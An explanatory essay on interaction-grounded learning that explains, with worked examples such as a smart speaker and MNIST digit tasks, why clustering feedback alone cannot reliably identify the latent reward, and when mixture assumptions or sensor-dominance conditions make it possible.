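# Why clustering feedback data cannot reliably recover the reward an interactive learner needs

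## Learning from feedback that carries no reward label

Interaction-grounded learning is a machine learning problem in which a program has to find out which of its actions work using only its surroundings' reactions, without being given a score. For example, a smart speaker's owner asks for something to listen to, the speaker plays the news, and she clicks her tongue. Another evening it plays music and she hums. One of those sounds presumably means that she is pleased, but the manufacturer has never met her and did not program the speaker to recognize either sound. The problem is how the speaker could learn which reactions mean success.

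*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) named the problem. Its opening example is a prosthetic arm that adapts to its wearer's control signals. It also describes robots that must interpret a user's own hand gestures and computers that read electroencephalography (EEG) signals, the electrical activity that electrodes pick up on the scalp. These reactions differ from one individual to the next, so a fixed dictionary of their meanings won't work for everyone. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) gives the example of tail wagging, which can show that a dog is pleased about its dinner but that a cat is displeased.

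Engineers usually get around this with a calibration session. *The Open Vault Challenge* (Grizou, 2019) describes the circular problem that makes calibration necessary. The machine must decode the user's signals to infer what the user wants, but training a decoder requires signals whose meaning is already known. During calibration, engineers tell the user what to do, so every recorded signal has a label. This is tedious and often has to be repeated, because sensors move and brain signals drift. Xie and colleagues also mention locked-in patients, who may be conscious but cannot respond in any other way that would show what their brain signals mean.

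The same difficulty arises with chatbots. Few users rate an answer, but nearly all of them do something next, such as copy it or type a reply. These actions are ambiguous signs of satisfaction. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a user may be satisfied with a response and still not copy it.

### From contextual bandits to hidden rewards

The contextual bandit is the standard model of one-step decisions. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes it as a series of rounds in which an algorithm observes a context, picks an action and receives a reward between 0 and 1. In the typical example, a news site, the context is the reader's profile, the action is the article displayed, and the reward is a click. The algorithm learns how well the displayed article did, but not how the other articles would have done.

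Interaction-grounded learning (IGL) keeps these rounds but hides the reward. In Xie and colleagues' version, the environment draws a context x from a fixed distribution and shows it to the learner, which chooses one of K actions, a. The environment then generates a latent reward r, equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a feedback vector y, a list of numbers that might encode a sound, an image or a stretch of EEG. The reward still exists, since the speaker's owner either was pleased or was not, but the learner receives only y.

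A policy, written π, is a rule that chooses an action for each context, possibly at random. Its value is the average latent reward it earns,

V(π) = E[r], with x drawn from the usual contexts and a chosen by π.

A speaker that pleases its owner on seven requests out of ten has a policy of value 0.7. The learner aims to find the policy with the highest value from triples (x, a, y) alone. In a contextual bandit, the learner can estimate V(π) by taking a suitably weighted average of its logged rewards, but in IGL it has no logged rewards to average.

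A table with a row for every context and a column for every action can hold the reward for each pair. In supervised learning, the ordinary way of training a classifier, the learner sees the whole row for each context. In a contextual bandit, it sees only one cell per round. In IGL, the learner also chooses one cell per round, but it sees a reaction instead of the reward.

Brain-computer interfaces show how much that last difference matters. *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning* (Xavier Fidêncio, Grün and colleagues, 2025) treated such an interface as a contextual bandit. The context was EEG recorded while a person imagined moving the left or right hand, and the action was the program's guess about which hand. The reward was 1 unless the person's brain then produced an error-related potential, a characteristic response to noticing a mistake.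 The agents learned useful policies, but the tests were offline and assumed perfect detection of the error response by taking it from the true labels. Actual detectors make mistakes. In the thirteen studies of human-robot collaboration reviewed in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026), average detection accuracy ranged from 54 to 87.2 percent. Those teams also knew which signal they were trying to detect, while an IGL learner starts without being told which signal marks an error.

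The original setting covers only single decisions. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends it to sequences of decisions, such as a conversation of several turns with one reaction at the end. The one-step case already contains the whole problem of working out what the feedback means.

### The two-stage method

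Most approaches to IGL look for a reward decoder ψ, a function that maps a feedback vector y to a number between 0 and 1, meant to approximate the probability of success given that feedback. With a good decoder, the learner could average ψ(y) in place of the missing reward r and treat the problem as a contextual bandit. Building a decoder would be routine with a few thousand reactions labeled "pleased" or "annoyed", but in IGL the learner has no such labels.

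Clustering is a candidate method for learning from this feedback because it needs no labels. A clustering algorithm divides a collection into groups whose members resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. The best-known example, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres. It assigns each item to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The output is a group number for every item, but the numbers are arbitrary and don't rank the groups from worse to better.

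The two-stage method runs clustering before a bandit algorithm. In the first stage, the speaker acts at random for a while, stores its triples, and clusters the recorded sounds without using the contexts or actions. If all goes well, the sounds fall into hums and clicks. A person or a rule then designates one cluster as success, which defines the decoder ψ, with ψ(y) = 1 for sounds in that cluster and 0 for the others. In the second stage, the speaker replaces each sound in the stored triples with its decoded reward and passes the result to an ordinary contextual bandit algorithm. That algorithm treats the decoded rewards as genuine, so any mistake in the first stage carries over to the policy.

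The approach is attractive because both parts are mature technology, and engineers already combine them in related ways. A music streaming service gave its contextual bandit a reward of 1 whenever a user streamed for at least 30 seconds. *Deriving User- and Content-specific Rewards for Contextual Bandits* (2019) replaced that single threshold with rewards that depend on the kind of user and the kind of content, using an unsupervised method that clusters users and content at the same time. The new rewards improved the expected stream rate by more than 25 percent. However, the method did not cluster reactions, and its designers assumed from the start that longer listening was a better sign, whereas nothing establishes in advance whether a hum picked up by the smart speaker is a good or bad sign.

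Typed replies come with even more meaning. *WildReward* (2026) sorted chatbot users' replies into five levels of satisfaction, discarded those that stayed ambiguous, and kept about 186,000 examples for training reward models. It described the levels before sorting began and relied on an understanding of language that came from outside the conversations.

### Marginal and joint distributions

The first stage uses only the sounds. Suppose two households each own a speaker that picks news or music at random on 200 mornings and 200 evenings. The invented counts in the table below show what the first stage leaves out.

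| Time | Speaker plays | Household A: hums | Household A: clicks | Household B: hums | Household B: clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | News | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Morning | Music | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Evening | News | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Evening | Music | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| **Total** | | **200** | **200** | **200** | **200** |

The bottom row gives the marginal distribution of feedback, which is how often each sound occurs regardless of what came before it. It is the same in both households, half hums and half clicks. The four rows above give the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of context, action and feedback occurs, and in these rows the households are opposites. If a hum means pleasure in both, household A wants news in the morning and music in the evening, and household B wants the reverse.

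The two-stage method uses the joint distribution only in its second stage, where a bandit algorithm learns from every row. If the first stage has correctly marked hums as success, the algorithm finds the right policy for each household. But the first stage decides what a hum means from the sounds alone, and in this example the totals don't help it decide. If household A hums when annoyed, a speaker that treats hums as success will settle on news in the morning and music in the evening, and will displease its owner nine times out of ten.

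Grizou's vault shows how a learner can use the joint distribution instead. The vault colours some digits yellow and others grey, and the user, who has one digit of a code in mind, presses a button to report that digit's colour. The buttons are unmarked, and only the user knows which ones stand for yellow. For each possible digit, the algorithm labels every button press with that digit's colour at the time. It rules out a digit if the same button is labelled yellow on one press and grey on another, which soon happens for every digit except the right one. The algorithm thus works out the code and the meaning of the buttons together. This method assumes that every press is an honest report about a single digit.

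### What identifiable means

More data would not help the speaker that misreads household A, because the totals would still be half and half after ten million evenings. Statisticians distinguish this problem from a shortage of data. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, trace the word "identifiability" to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 distinguished between small-sample errors and the limits that remain "even from an infinite number of observations".

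A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of what the learner observes determines it. Basse and Bojinov formalize this using the set of all situations under consideration, a function that gives what the observer would see in each situation, and a function that gives the quantity of interest. The quantity is identifiable when it has the same value in any two situations that look the same to the observer. For example, an observer who knows only that a number's square is 4 cannot tell whether the number is 2 or −2. Measuring the square more accurately does not help, but learning that the number is positive shows that it is 2.

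For the speakers, the set holds four situations, since the counts may come from household A or household B, and hums may mean pleasure or annoyance. An observer who knows only the marginal distribution cannot tell the four apart. The joint distribution identifies the household, which leaves two situations with opposite best policies. To choose between them, the observer needs another fact, which could be that hums mean pleasure or could concern the task. For instance, if the speaker chose among ten kinds of programme and only one suited each time of day, random choices would mostly fail, so the rarer sound would mean success.

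Whether a learner can identify the reward depends on which observations it uses and which situations its assumptions rule out. It has to assume something, as *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) shows with a short example. Suppose the feedback merely repeats the context and the action, and these two determine the reward. Then a perfect decoder exists, since anyone who knew the reward rule could work out the reward from the feedback. But the feedback adds nothing to what the learner already had, and every possible reward rule fits the data equally well, so the learner cannot tell which decoder is correct.

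### The basic digit task

Xie and colleagues' first experiment uses images of handwritten digits from a simulator that produces endless variations on MNIST, a standard collection of such images. In each round, the context is an image of a digit and the action is a guess from 0 to 9. The latent reward is 1 if the guess is right. The feedback is an image of a handwritten 1 after a correct guess and of a handwritten 0 after a wrong one. The simulator picks this image at random from a large stock, so the learner sees many different 1s and 0s, all as grids of pixels.

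The learner sees two kinds of picture as feedback and doesn't know the human convention that 1 means "correct". The task would make just as much sense to the learner if a 0 appeared after success. The digit in the feedback is also unrelated to the digit in the context, except that it shows whether the guess was right.

For the batch version of the experiment, the researchers collected 60,000 rounds under the uniform policy, which picks each of the ten actions with equal probability whatever the context. That policy has value 1/10, so about 6,000 of the feedback images should be ones and about 54,000 zeros. Xie and colleagues say that clustering the feedback solves this task. Zeros and ones look different, so a reasonable clustering algorithm will separate them, and because a random guess is usually wrong, the smaller group must be success. A contextual bandit algorithm can then learn a policy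 from these inferred rewards. But identifying the smaller group as success relies on knowing that only one guess in ten is right, which the images don't show.

The same paper proves that the method can fail even with unlimited data when the feedback comes from all ten digits. Researchers have drawn different conclusions about what a learner needs. Some think the patterns in the feedback are enough, because in practice success and failure provoke reactions different enough for an algorithm to tell apart and label. Others think the learner can recover the reward from its own interactions if it uses the joint distribution and if assumptions hold about what the feedback depends on and how often random actions succeed. A third view is that someone must supply outside information about which reactions mean success, either as a few labelled examples or as a policy whose quality the designer already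 knows.

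## Ten tasks with identical feedback: the proof that clustering can fail

Clustering solves the basic digit task because random guesses mostly fail, so the smaller of the two feedback groups must represent success. In their 2021 paper, Xie, Langford and colleagues constructed a set of tasks in which the feedback falls into ten equal groups. Their Theorem 6 uses these tasks to prove that no method can learn a reliable reward decoder from the feedback alone.

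The theorem assumes conditions that strongly favor the two-stage method. The learner has unlimited data, so the first stage works from the exact marginal distribution of feedback, P(y), instead of a sample. This stage may use any unsupervised method, meaning any procedure that takes P(y) and returns a decoder ψ, such as k-means or a neural network. The only restriction is that it cannot use any record of which contexts and actions came before which feedback. The second stage uses a perfect bandit algorithm, which always finds the policy with the highest average decoded reward.

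Write π* for the best policy in a task and π̂ for the policy that the bandit algorithm returns, which is the one that maximizes E[ψ(y)]. The theorem says that for every unsupervised method there is a task in which

V(π*) − V(π̂) = 1.

Policy values lie between 0 and 1, so this is the largest possible loss. The learned policy always fails on a task where the best policy always succeeds. The task is chosen after the method, because no single task makes every method fail. For any given task, some method will happen to return the right decoder.

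### A smaller example with three digits

An appendix to the 2021 paper contains a smaller example in which the feedback images show only the digits 0, 1 and 2. Under the uniform policy, 80 percent of the images are zeros, 10 percent are ones and 10 percent are twos. Either 1 or 2 may mean success. If 1 means success, a tenth of the guesses succeed, and the failures show a 0 eight times out of nine and a 2 once out of nine. If 2 means success, the same is true with 1 and 2 swapped. Both cases produce the same totals, so no number of feedback images can show which one is true. The rule that worked in the basic task doesn't help either, because knowing that one guess in ten succeeds rules out 0 as the sign of success but fits 1 and 2 equally well.

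Whether a wrong decoder does any harm depends on its slope, Δψ, which is its average output after success minus its average output after failure. In all the tasks in this section, the feedback depends only on whether the guess was right. The average decoded reward of a policy π is therefore

E[ψ(y)] = f + Δψ · V(π),

where f is the decoder's average output after failure. If the slope is positive, a policy with a higher true value also has a higher decoded value, and the bandit algorithm finds the best policy. If the slope is negative, the ranking is upside down and the algorithm finds the worst one. The table gives the slope of three decoders in the three-digit example. Each decoder outputs 1 for the digits it marks as success and 0 for the others.

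| Digits marked as success | Slope if 1 means success | Slope if 2 means success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | −1/9 |
| 2 only | −1/9 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 8/9 | 8/9 |

A designer who marks only one of the rare digits has an even chance of picking the wrong one, in which case the learner always fails. Marking both avoids this risk. The decoder then misclassifies one failure in nine, but the slope stays positive whichever digit means success, so the bandit algorithm still finds the best policy. A learner can therefore sometimes find the best policy without knowing what the feedback means.

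However, clustering may not find the safe decoder. If a designer asks for two clusters, an algorithm that groups images by appearance might put the curved 0 and 2 together and leave the straight 1 on its own. Marking the smaller cluster as success would then work in one case and fail completely in the other. A cautious designer could still avoid this failure in the three-digit example, so a proof that covers every unsupervised method has to rule out that possibility.

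### The ten-task proof

The ten tasks differ from the basic digit task only in their feedback. In task i, where i is a digit from 0 to 9, a right guess produces an image of the digit i. A wrong guess produces an image of one of the other nine digits, chosen with equal probability. In task 3, for example, an image of a 3 means success and an image of any other digit means failure. Anyone who knew the success digit could determine the reward from the feedback.

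Under the uniform policy, a guess is right with probability 1/10, so in task 3 a tenth of the feedback images are threes. Each other digit, such as 7, appears when the guess is wrong and the environment draws that digit, which has probability 9/10 × 1/9 = 1/10. Every digit therefore makes up a tenth of the feedback. The same calculation applies to each of the ten tasks, so the marginal distribution P(y) is identical in all of them. An unsupervised method receives only P(y), so it has to use the same decoder for all ten tasks.

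That decoder may be as complicated as the designer likes, but for ranking policies only its average output on each digit matters. Call these averages s₀ to s₉, and call their overall mean s̄. In task i, the average output after success is sᵢ, and the average output after failure is the mean of the other nine. Subtracting gives the slope in task i:

Δψ = (10/9)(sᵢ − s̄).

The slope is positive only in tasks whose success digit scores above the mean. Deviations from a mean sum to zero, so the slopes across the ten tasks do too. A decoder with a positive slope in one task must therefore have a negative slope in another.

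In the task whose success digit has the lowest score, that score is below the mean and the slope is negative, unless all ten scores are equal. The perfect bandit algorithm maximizes f + Δψ · V(π), which with a negative slope means making V(π) as small as possible. It returns a policy that guesses wrong every time and has value 0. The best policy names the digit in the image and has value 1, so the loss is 1.

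Suppose, for instance, that the designer clusters the images perfectly and marks the threes as success. In task 7, every right guess produces a 7, which the decoder scores as 0. A wrong guess produces a 3 one time in nine, so wrong guesses earn an average decoded reward of about 0.11, and the bandit algorithm learns to prefer them. More data makes the outcome worse. With only a few rounds, the algorithm could not reliably measure a difference of 0.11 and might do about as well as random guessing, which is right a tenth of the time, but with unlimited rounds it would measure the difference exactly and always guess wrong.

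In the remaining case, the decoder gives all ten digits the same average score. The slope is then zero in every task, and all policies have the same decoded value. A perfect bandit algorithm may therefore return the always-wrong policy, again with a loss of 1. A program with a lucky tie-breaking rule could return the right policy instead, for example if it guesses the digit in the image by default.

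A small extension of the ten tasks removes most of that luck. Suppose the right guess is the digit in the image plus a shift k from 0 to 9, wrapping from 9 back to 0. If the decoder gives every image the same score, the decoded data are identical for all ten shifts, so the program's choice cannot depend on the shift. For any image, each guess is right under exactly one shift, so any policy the program chooses has an average value of 1/10 across the shifts and loses at least 0.9 under at least one of them.

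### Why more accurate clustering does not help

In the ten tasks, the two-stage method would fail even if clustering found the ten digits perfectly. Clustering algorithms have become good at finding digits. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Converge to Surprise*, clustered images from MNIST and two other simple collections without telling their network how many classes there were, and reported state-of-the-art results for that setting. Their method splits each image's pixels into two partial views in a chessboard pattern, then favours networks that assign both views to the same cluster more often than chance would predict. This procedure uses only the images. If they were feedback from one of the ten tasks, its input would be the same whichever task it was, so its output could not identify the success digit.

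The usual way of grading clustering methods makes this gap easy to overlook. Zhang and Liu explain that when methods sort images into a known number of clusters, researchers use a matching algorithm to pair the clusters with the true class labels before measuring accuracy. A high score shows that some assignment of names to clusters would be nearly right, but researchers find that assignment using the true labels, which the learner here does not have.

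A designer who wants a yes-or-no reward might ask for two clusters instead of ten. The algorithm then has to group different digits together, and it will do so by appearance. *Cohort Organized Learning* (2026) tried something similar, forcing the ten MNIST digits into four clusters. Each group contained several digits and was not very consistent. The average images of the six largest groups from five training runs resembled a 1, a 0, a 7, a 4, a 6 and a 9. The paper concludes that clustering can yield useful information even with the wrong number of clusters, which is reasonable for exploring a collection of images. But how similar two digits look is unrelated to which digit follows a right guess, so grouping them by appearance doesn't recover the reward.

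The ten digits can also be divided into two groups in many ways. Each digit can go in either group, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 assignments. Two of these leave one group empty. The remaining 1,022 include every split twice, once for each choice of which group to call success, so there are 511 different splits.

Knowing how often random guesses succeed removes most of these possibilities. If the rate is one in ten and each digit always means the same thing, the success group must contain exactly one digit, which leaves ten candidates, the ten tasks of the proof. If the rate were three in ten, the success group would contain three digits and there would be 120 candidates.

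The count of 511 still treats each digit as indivisible. Statisticians know a more general version of the problem from the study of mixtures, which are distributions made by combining several simpler ones in fixed proportions. Feedback in interaction-grounded learning is a mixture of two components, the feedback after success and the feedback after failure. Aragam, Dan and colleagues (2018), in *Identifiability of Nonparametric Mixture Models and Bayes Optimal Clustering*, point out that any way of dividing up the space of possible observations gives a valid decomposition. For two components, the reason is an identity that holds for every set A of feedback vectors that contains some but not all of the feedback:

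P(y) = P(A) · P(y | A) + P(not A) · P(y | not A).

A statistician can call A "success" and everything else "failure", and the two parts will add up to exactly the distribution the learner observed. This is true even if the statistician knows in advance that there are two components.

To choose one decomposition over the others, the statistician has to assume something about the components' shapes or arrangement. Aragam and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture of three bell curves. It has only one decomposition into bell curves, but if the components can be any distributions whose tails thin out about as fast as a bell curve's, there are at least three equally good ways to write it as a mixture of two components. They also prove that a mixture can be identifiable under further conditions, which in effect require pieces of the same component to lie close together and far from pieces of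 other components.

The ten tasks violate the assumption that each component is a single clump. Success is one clump of similar images, but failure is nine clumps that look as different from one another as they do from success. *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) makes the general objection that using clustering for classification relies on each cluster corresponding to exactly one class, which it says rarely holds in practice. Without that condition, even a perfect clustering can produce a poor classifier.

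### Hedging across the ten tasks

The proof needs only one task in which the decoder fails, and the marked-both decoder in the three-digit example suggests that a designer could make failures rare. Suppose a decoder outputs 1 for m of the ten digits and 0 for the rest, where m is between 1 and 9. If a task's success digit is among the m, the average output is 1 after success and (m − 1)/9 after failure, because m − 1 of the nine failure digits also score 1. The slope is therefore (10 − m)/9. If the success digit is not among the m, the slope is −m/9. So the decoder ranks policies correctly in exactly m of the ten tasks.

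| Digits marked as success (m) | Tasks with correct ranking | Slope in those tasks | Slope in the other tasks | Rough data requirement where the ranking is correct, relative to a slope of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1/9 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 7/9 | −3/9 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5/9 | −5/9 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 7 | 3/9 | −7/9 | 9 |
| 9 | 9 | 1/9 | −1 | 81 |

The usual two-stage method, shown in the first row, marks one cluster as success and fails in nine of the ten tasks. A designer who instead excludes one digit and marks the other nine as success fails in only one task.

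The last column shows how much harder this hedge makes it to tell policies apart. If two policies have true values of 0.6 and 0.5, their decoded values differ by 0.1 with a slope of 1, but by only about 0.011 with a slope of 1/9. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so detecting a difference nine times smaller takes about 9² = 81 times as many rounds. If 700 rounds were enough with a perfect decoder, the hedged decoder would need about 56,700, close to the 60,000 that the researchers collected for the basic task.

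Whether collecting that much data is practical depends on the application. A simulator can easily produce 60,000 digit guesses, but the owner of a smart speaker would have to put up with decades of random news and music. The amount of data needed also rises quickly with the variety of feedback. With 100 equally common reactions, one of which means success, a decoder that marks 99 of them has a slope of 1/99 in the tasks where it works, so it needs about 9,800 times as much data as a perfect decoder.

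Randomness can also weaken the result. Many clustering algorithms make random choices, so they may return different decoders when run twice on the same data. The proof shows that each decoder fails in some task, but different decoders may fail in different tasks. Suppose a designer picks the digit to cross out at random. In any given task, the success digit survives with probability 9/10, and a perfect bandit algorithm with unlimited data then finds the best policy. With probability 1/10 the success digit is crossed out and the learner is always wrong, so the expected loss is 0.1 in every task.

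No decoder with unequal scores can get the average loss across the ten tasks below 0.1, because the slopes add up to zero and at least one of them must be negative. So every decoder fails completely in at least one task. This worst-case claim doesn't imply that decoders fail in most tasks, or that an engineer would meet the failing task. An engineer who has good reason to think some of the ten tasks are likelier than others can mark the likelier digits and often succeed. That reason can't come from the feedback's marginal distribution, which is the same in all ten tasks.

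### The methods that the theorem covers

Theorem 6 applies to methods that learn the decoder from the marginal distribution of feedback under one fixed policy. It does not cover methods that collect feedback under several policies or use the joint distribution.

The ten tasks produce identical feedback only because the learner guesses at random. If it switched to a policy that is right half the time, half of the feedback images in task 3 would be threes, and each other digit would make up about 5.6 percent. In task 7, half would be sevens. The marginal distributions would then differ between tasks, so the proof would no longer hold.

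Lu and colleagues proved two results about ordinary classification that show how much a second collection of data can add. In their setting, an engineer has unlabelled examples from two classes and wants to calculate a classifier's error rate by applying a fixed formula to its outputs. When the classes don't overlap, no formula based on a single collection of examples works for every classifier. A formula does exist if the engineer has two collections that contain the classes in different proportions, and knows the share of positive examples in each collection and in the population where the classifier will be used.

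The same idea applies to decoder slopes. Suppose the designer collects feedback under two policies whose true values are θ and θ′. The decoder's average outputs are f + θΔψ under one and f + θ′Δψ under the other, and subtracting them leaves

(θ − θ′) · Δψ.

A designer who knows the values of both policies can divide by their difference to get the slope of any decoder, without any labelled reactions. Someone who knows only which policy is better can still tell whether the slope is positive. Both methods require each outcome to produce the same mix of feedback under the two policies, as it does in the ten tasks.

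A learner can also stay with one policy and keep the contexts and actions attached to the feedback. Theorem 6 doesn't cover a method that clusters the images and then checks which cluster appears after particular context-action pairs. The 2021 paper's method can solve all ten tasks by learning the decoder and the policy together. The two-stage method therefore fails on these tasks because its first stage discards information the learner already has.

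Some other tasks are impossible for any learner, whatever it does with its data. One is the earlier example in which the feedback only repeats the context and action. In the same 2022 paper, Xie and colleagues also proved that complete records cannot distinguish a task from its mirror image, in which success and failure are swapped. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2024) also accepts that learning a reward decoder is impossible without additional assumptions.

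In recent work on longer interactions, Zhang and colleagues describe a further case, in which a conversation can reach a state where every available action earns the same expected reward. The feedback then looks the same whichever action the learner takes, so the joint distribution carries no information about whether that reward is high or low. The learner therefore cannot decide whether to steer towards the state or away from it. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm requires the designer to supply the reward value for that state, and they suggest zero for a chatbot that has fallen back on a generic "I don't know".

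## The case for clustering: when reward is the strongest pattern in the feedback

The ten tasks are a constructed worst case in which feedback signals failure in nine unrelated ways, and few people react like that. The smart speaker's owner hums when pleased and clicks her tongue when annoyed, and an algorithm can separate the two sounds without knowing what the speaker played. If most useful feedback resembles hers, the failure that Xie and colleagues proved possible may seldom occur in practice.

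Clustering also has few data requirements. A manufacturer may have years of recorded sounds with no note of what each speaker was playing, or logs from speakers that always played the news in the morning. Methods that need the joint distribution can't use the recordings and learn little from the logs. Clustering can build a decoder from either, so the manufacturer needs new interactions only for the bandit stage.

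### When two groups are recoverable

Suppose an engineer reduces each sound to one number y, such as its pitch. The marginal distribution of feedback is then a two-component mixture,

p(y) = θ · p₁(y) + (1 − θ) · p₀(y),

where p₁ is the distribution of pitch after success, p₀ is the distribution after failure, and θ is the value of the policy that was running. Clustering recovers the reward from p(y) under four conditions:

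- Each outcome produces the same distribution of feedback whatever the context and action.
- The engineer can assume shapes for p₁ and p₀ that allow only one way of splitting the mixture.
- No other source of variation divides the feedback more strongly.
- Something outside the mixture establishes which component is success.

The second condition is mixture identifiability. A family of mixtures is identifiable if the overall distribution of any mixture in it uniquely determines the components and their proportions, apart from the components' names.

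Bell curves satisfy it, and an invented example shows how. Let pitch follow a bell curve after either outcome, with a standard deviation of 1 that the engineer knows from testing the microphone. Failures centre on 0, successes centre on 4, and random programmes succeed one time in five. The engineer knows none of these last three numbers and sees only the pooled recordings. Their mean is 0.8, their variance is 3.56, and their average cubed deviation from the mean is 6.144. If d is the success centre minus the failure centre, then

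θ(1 − θ)d² = 3.56 − 1 = 2.56

θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)d³ = 6.144.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives (1 − 2θ)d = 2.4. Since d² = 2.4² + 4 × 2.56 = 16, d is either 4 or −4. If d is 4, θ is 0.2, and if d is −4, θ is 0.8. Both solutions give the same two bells, one at 0 holding 80 percent of the sounds and one at 4 holding 20 percent. They differ only in which bell is success. An engineer who knows that random programmes usually fail can choose the smaller one, but that rule requires random actions. In old logs from a speaker that already pleased its owner most of the time, the larger bell would be success.

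A decoder that outputs 1 for pitches above 2 would misread about 2.3 percent of successes and the same share of failures. Its slope would be 0.95, so the bandit stage would need only about 1.1 times as much data as with a perfect decoder. Clustering can tolerate more overlap than this. If the centres were 2 apart, a cut halfway between them would have a slope of 0.68 and need about 2.1 times as much data. If they were 1 apart, the slope would be 0.38 and the cut would need nearly 7 times as much. At that distance, however, the pooled sounds form a single hump, and clustering can detect two groups only by relying on the assumption about bell curves.

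The third condition is easier to violate than it looks. With two clusters, k-means looks for the split that removes the most spread, which for two compact groups is about θ(1 − θ)d². The split by pitch removes 2.56. Suppose the engineer also records loudness, and the owner is near the speaker half the time and across the room the other half. If the two positions differ in loudness by g, splitting by position removes 0.25g², which exceeds 2.56 when g is greater than 3.2. Position can therefore determine the clusters even with a smaller gap than reward produces, because it divides the recordings evenly. If the owner's position is unrelated to how well the speaker chose, the resulting decoder has a slope of zero and every policy looks equally good. The engineer could reverse the outcome by recording loudness on a compressed scale, but can't tell from the recordings which scale is right.

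### Ranking tests by how often they disagree

Agreement among parts of the feedback can also be informative when those parts respond to the same hidden fact. For example, a clinic may have a cheap test and an expensive one for the same disease and never find out which patients were ill. Hanawal, Szepesvari and Saligrama (2016), in *Sequential Learning without Feedback*, studied how a learner could still choose the better test, a problem they called unsupervised sensor selection. Xie and colleagues count this problem as a special case of interaction-grounded learning.

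The sensors, or tests, form a sequence. Choosing sensor j means running every sensor up to j and using the last one's answer. The total cost is Cⱼ, on a scale where a wrong answer costs 1. Sensor j is wrong with probability γⱼ, so the learner's goal is to choose the sensor with the smallest Cⱼ + γⱼ. The learner is given the costs and the sensors' yes-or-no answers, but never the correct answer, so it can't measure γⱼ.

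It can measure how often two sensors disagree. When two yes-or-no answers differ, exactly one of them is right, which gives the identity

γᵢ − γⱼ = P(i and j disagree) − 2 · P(i is right and j is wrong).

If a later sensor j is never wrong when an earlier sensor i is right, the last term vanishes and the rate of disagreement equals the gain in accuracy. Hanawal and colleagues call this strong dominance. Real tests seldom satisfy it exactly. On a collection of diabetes records, they trained a cheap classifier on patient history and a costly one on all the measurements. The cheap one was wrong in 32 percent of cases and the costly one in 23 percent. In 6.5 percent of cases, the cheap one was right and the costly one wrong. They regard that 6.5 percent as small, but putting it into the identity gives a disagreement rate of 0.09 + 0.13 = 0.22, more than twice the true gain of 0.09.

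Weak dominance allows for such errors by requiring that the added cost of every sensor after the best one exceed the rate at which the two disagree. The disagreement rate is never smaller than the gain in accuracy, so a learner is always right to decline a further test whose added cost exceeds the disagreement rate. The diabetes figures show where this rule can go wrong. The learner correctly declines the costly test if it adds 0.30 and correctly runs it if it adds 0.05. If it adds 0.15, the test isn't worth running, since it prevents only 0.09 errors per patient, but the learner runs it anyway because the disagreement rate is 0.22. Weak dominance excludes cases like this, where the added cost falls between the gain in accuracy and the disagreement rate.

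*Online Algorithm for Unsupervised Sensor Selection* (Verma, Hanawal and colleagues, 2019) corrected the original definition, which had allowed the added cost to equal the disagreement rate. When the two are equal, no finite amount of data can determine which side of the boundary a problem is on. The paper proved that, with the strict inequality, the condition cannot be weakened, because no algorithm can learn every problem in any larger class that contains all the weakly dominant ones. Its algorithm's average loss per round shrinks towards zero when the condition holds. When the condition fails, the algorithm settles on the wrong sensor, and in simulations with gradually changing costs the switch came at the predicted point. *Thompson Sampling for Unsupervised Sequential Selection* (Verma, Hanawal and Hemachandra, 2020) later extended the theory to a different exploration rule, and *Online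 Algorithm for Unsupervised Sequential Selection with Contextual Information* (2020) extended it to problems with contexts.

These results are the best theoretical support for clustering, because they show that the distribution of feedback can be enough to choose an action. The rate at which two tests disagree can't, on its own, show which one is more accurate. Hanawal and colleagues therefore told the learner that later tests are more accurate. Verma and colleagues later showed that the learner doesn't need this information if weak dominance, an assumption about costs and errors, holds.

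Every test at the clinic is meant to detect whether the patient is ill. The speaker has no comparable set of signals about whether its owner liked the programme. Two microphones in her living room could both detect her humming, but their agreement would only confirm that she hummed, not whether she liked the programme.

### Whether data have one natural clustering

The bell curves and the dominance condition are assumptions about how the data arose. An engineer who would rather not make any might hope that the data contain one natural grouping that every sensible algorithm would find. In 2002 Kleinberg, in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, gave a reason for doubt. Kleinberg considered functions that take the distances between every pair of items and return a division into groups, and asked for three properties:

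- Scale-invariance: multiplying all the distances by the same positive number doesn't change the groups.
- Richness: for every possible division, some set of distances produces it.
- Consistency: shrinking distances inside groups and stretching distances between groups doesn't change the groups.

No function has all three properties, as an example with four recordings shows. Richness requires the function to put all four in one group for some distances and to split them into two pairs for others. By consistency, once the function returns those two pairs, it must return them whenever the distances within each pair are small enough and the distances between the pairs are large enough. Suppose that at most 1 within each pair and at least 10 between the pairs is enough. Suppose also that the function returns a single group whenever every distance is at most 1.

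If the distance is 0.05 inside each pair and 1 between the pairs, every distance is at most 1, so the function must return a single group. Multiplying every distance by 10, as if switching from centimetres to millimetres, gives 0.5 and 10, so the function must return two pairs. But scale-invariance requires the same grouping in both cases. Kleinberg's general proof works the same way with whatever thresholds the function has, and shows that a scale-invariant and consistent function can never return both a division and a finer version of it.

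The result is less of an obstacle than its title suggests. Kleinberg also showed that any two of the properties are compatible, using single linkage, a method that repeatedly merges the two closest groups. If the method stops at a fixed number of groups, it satisfies scale-invariance and consistency but not richness. A designer who wants one group for success and one for failure doesn't need any other number of groups, and so doesn't need richness.

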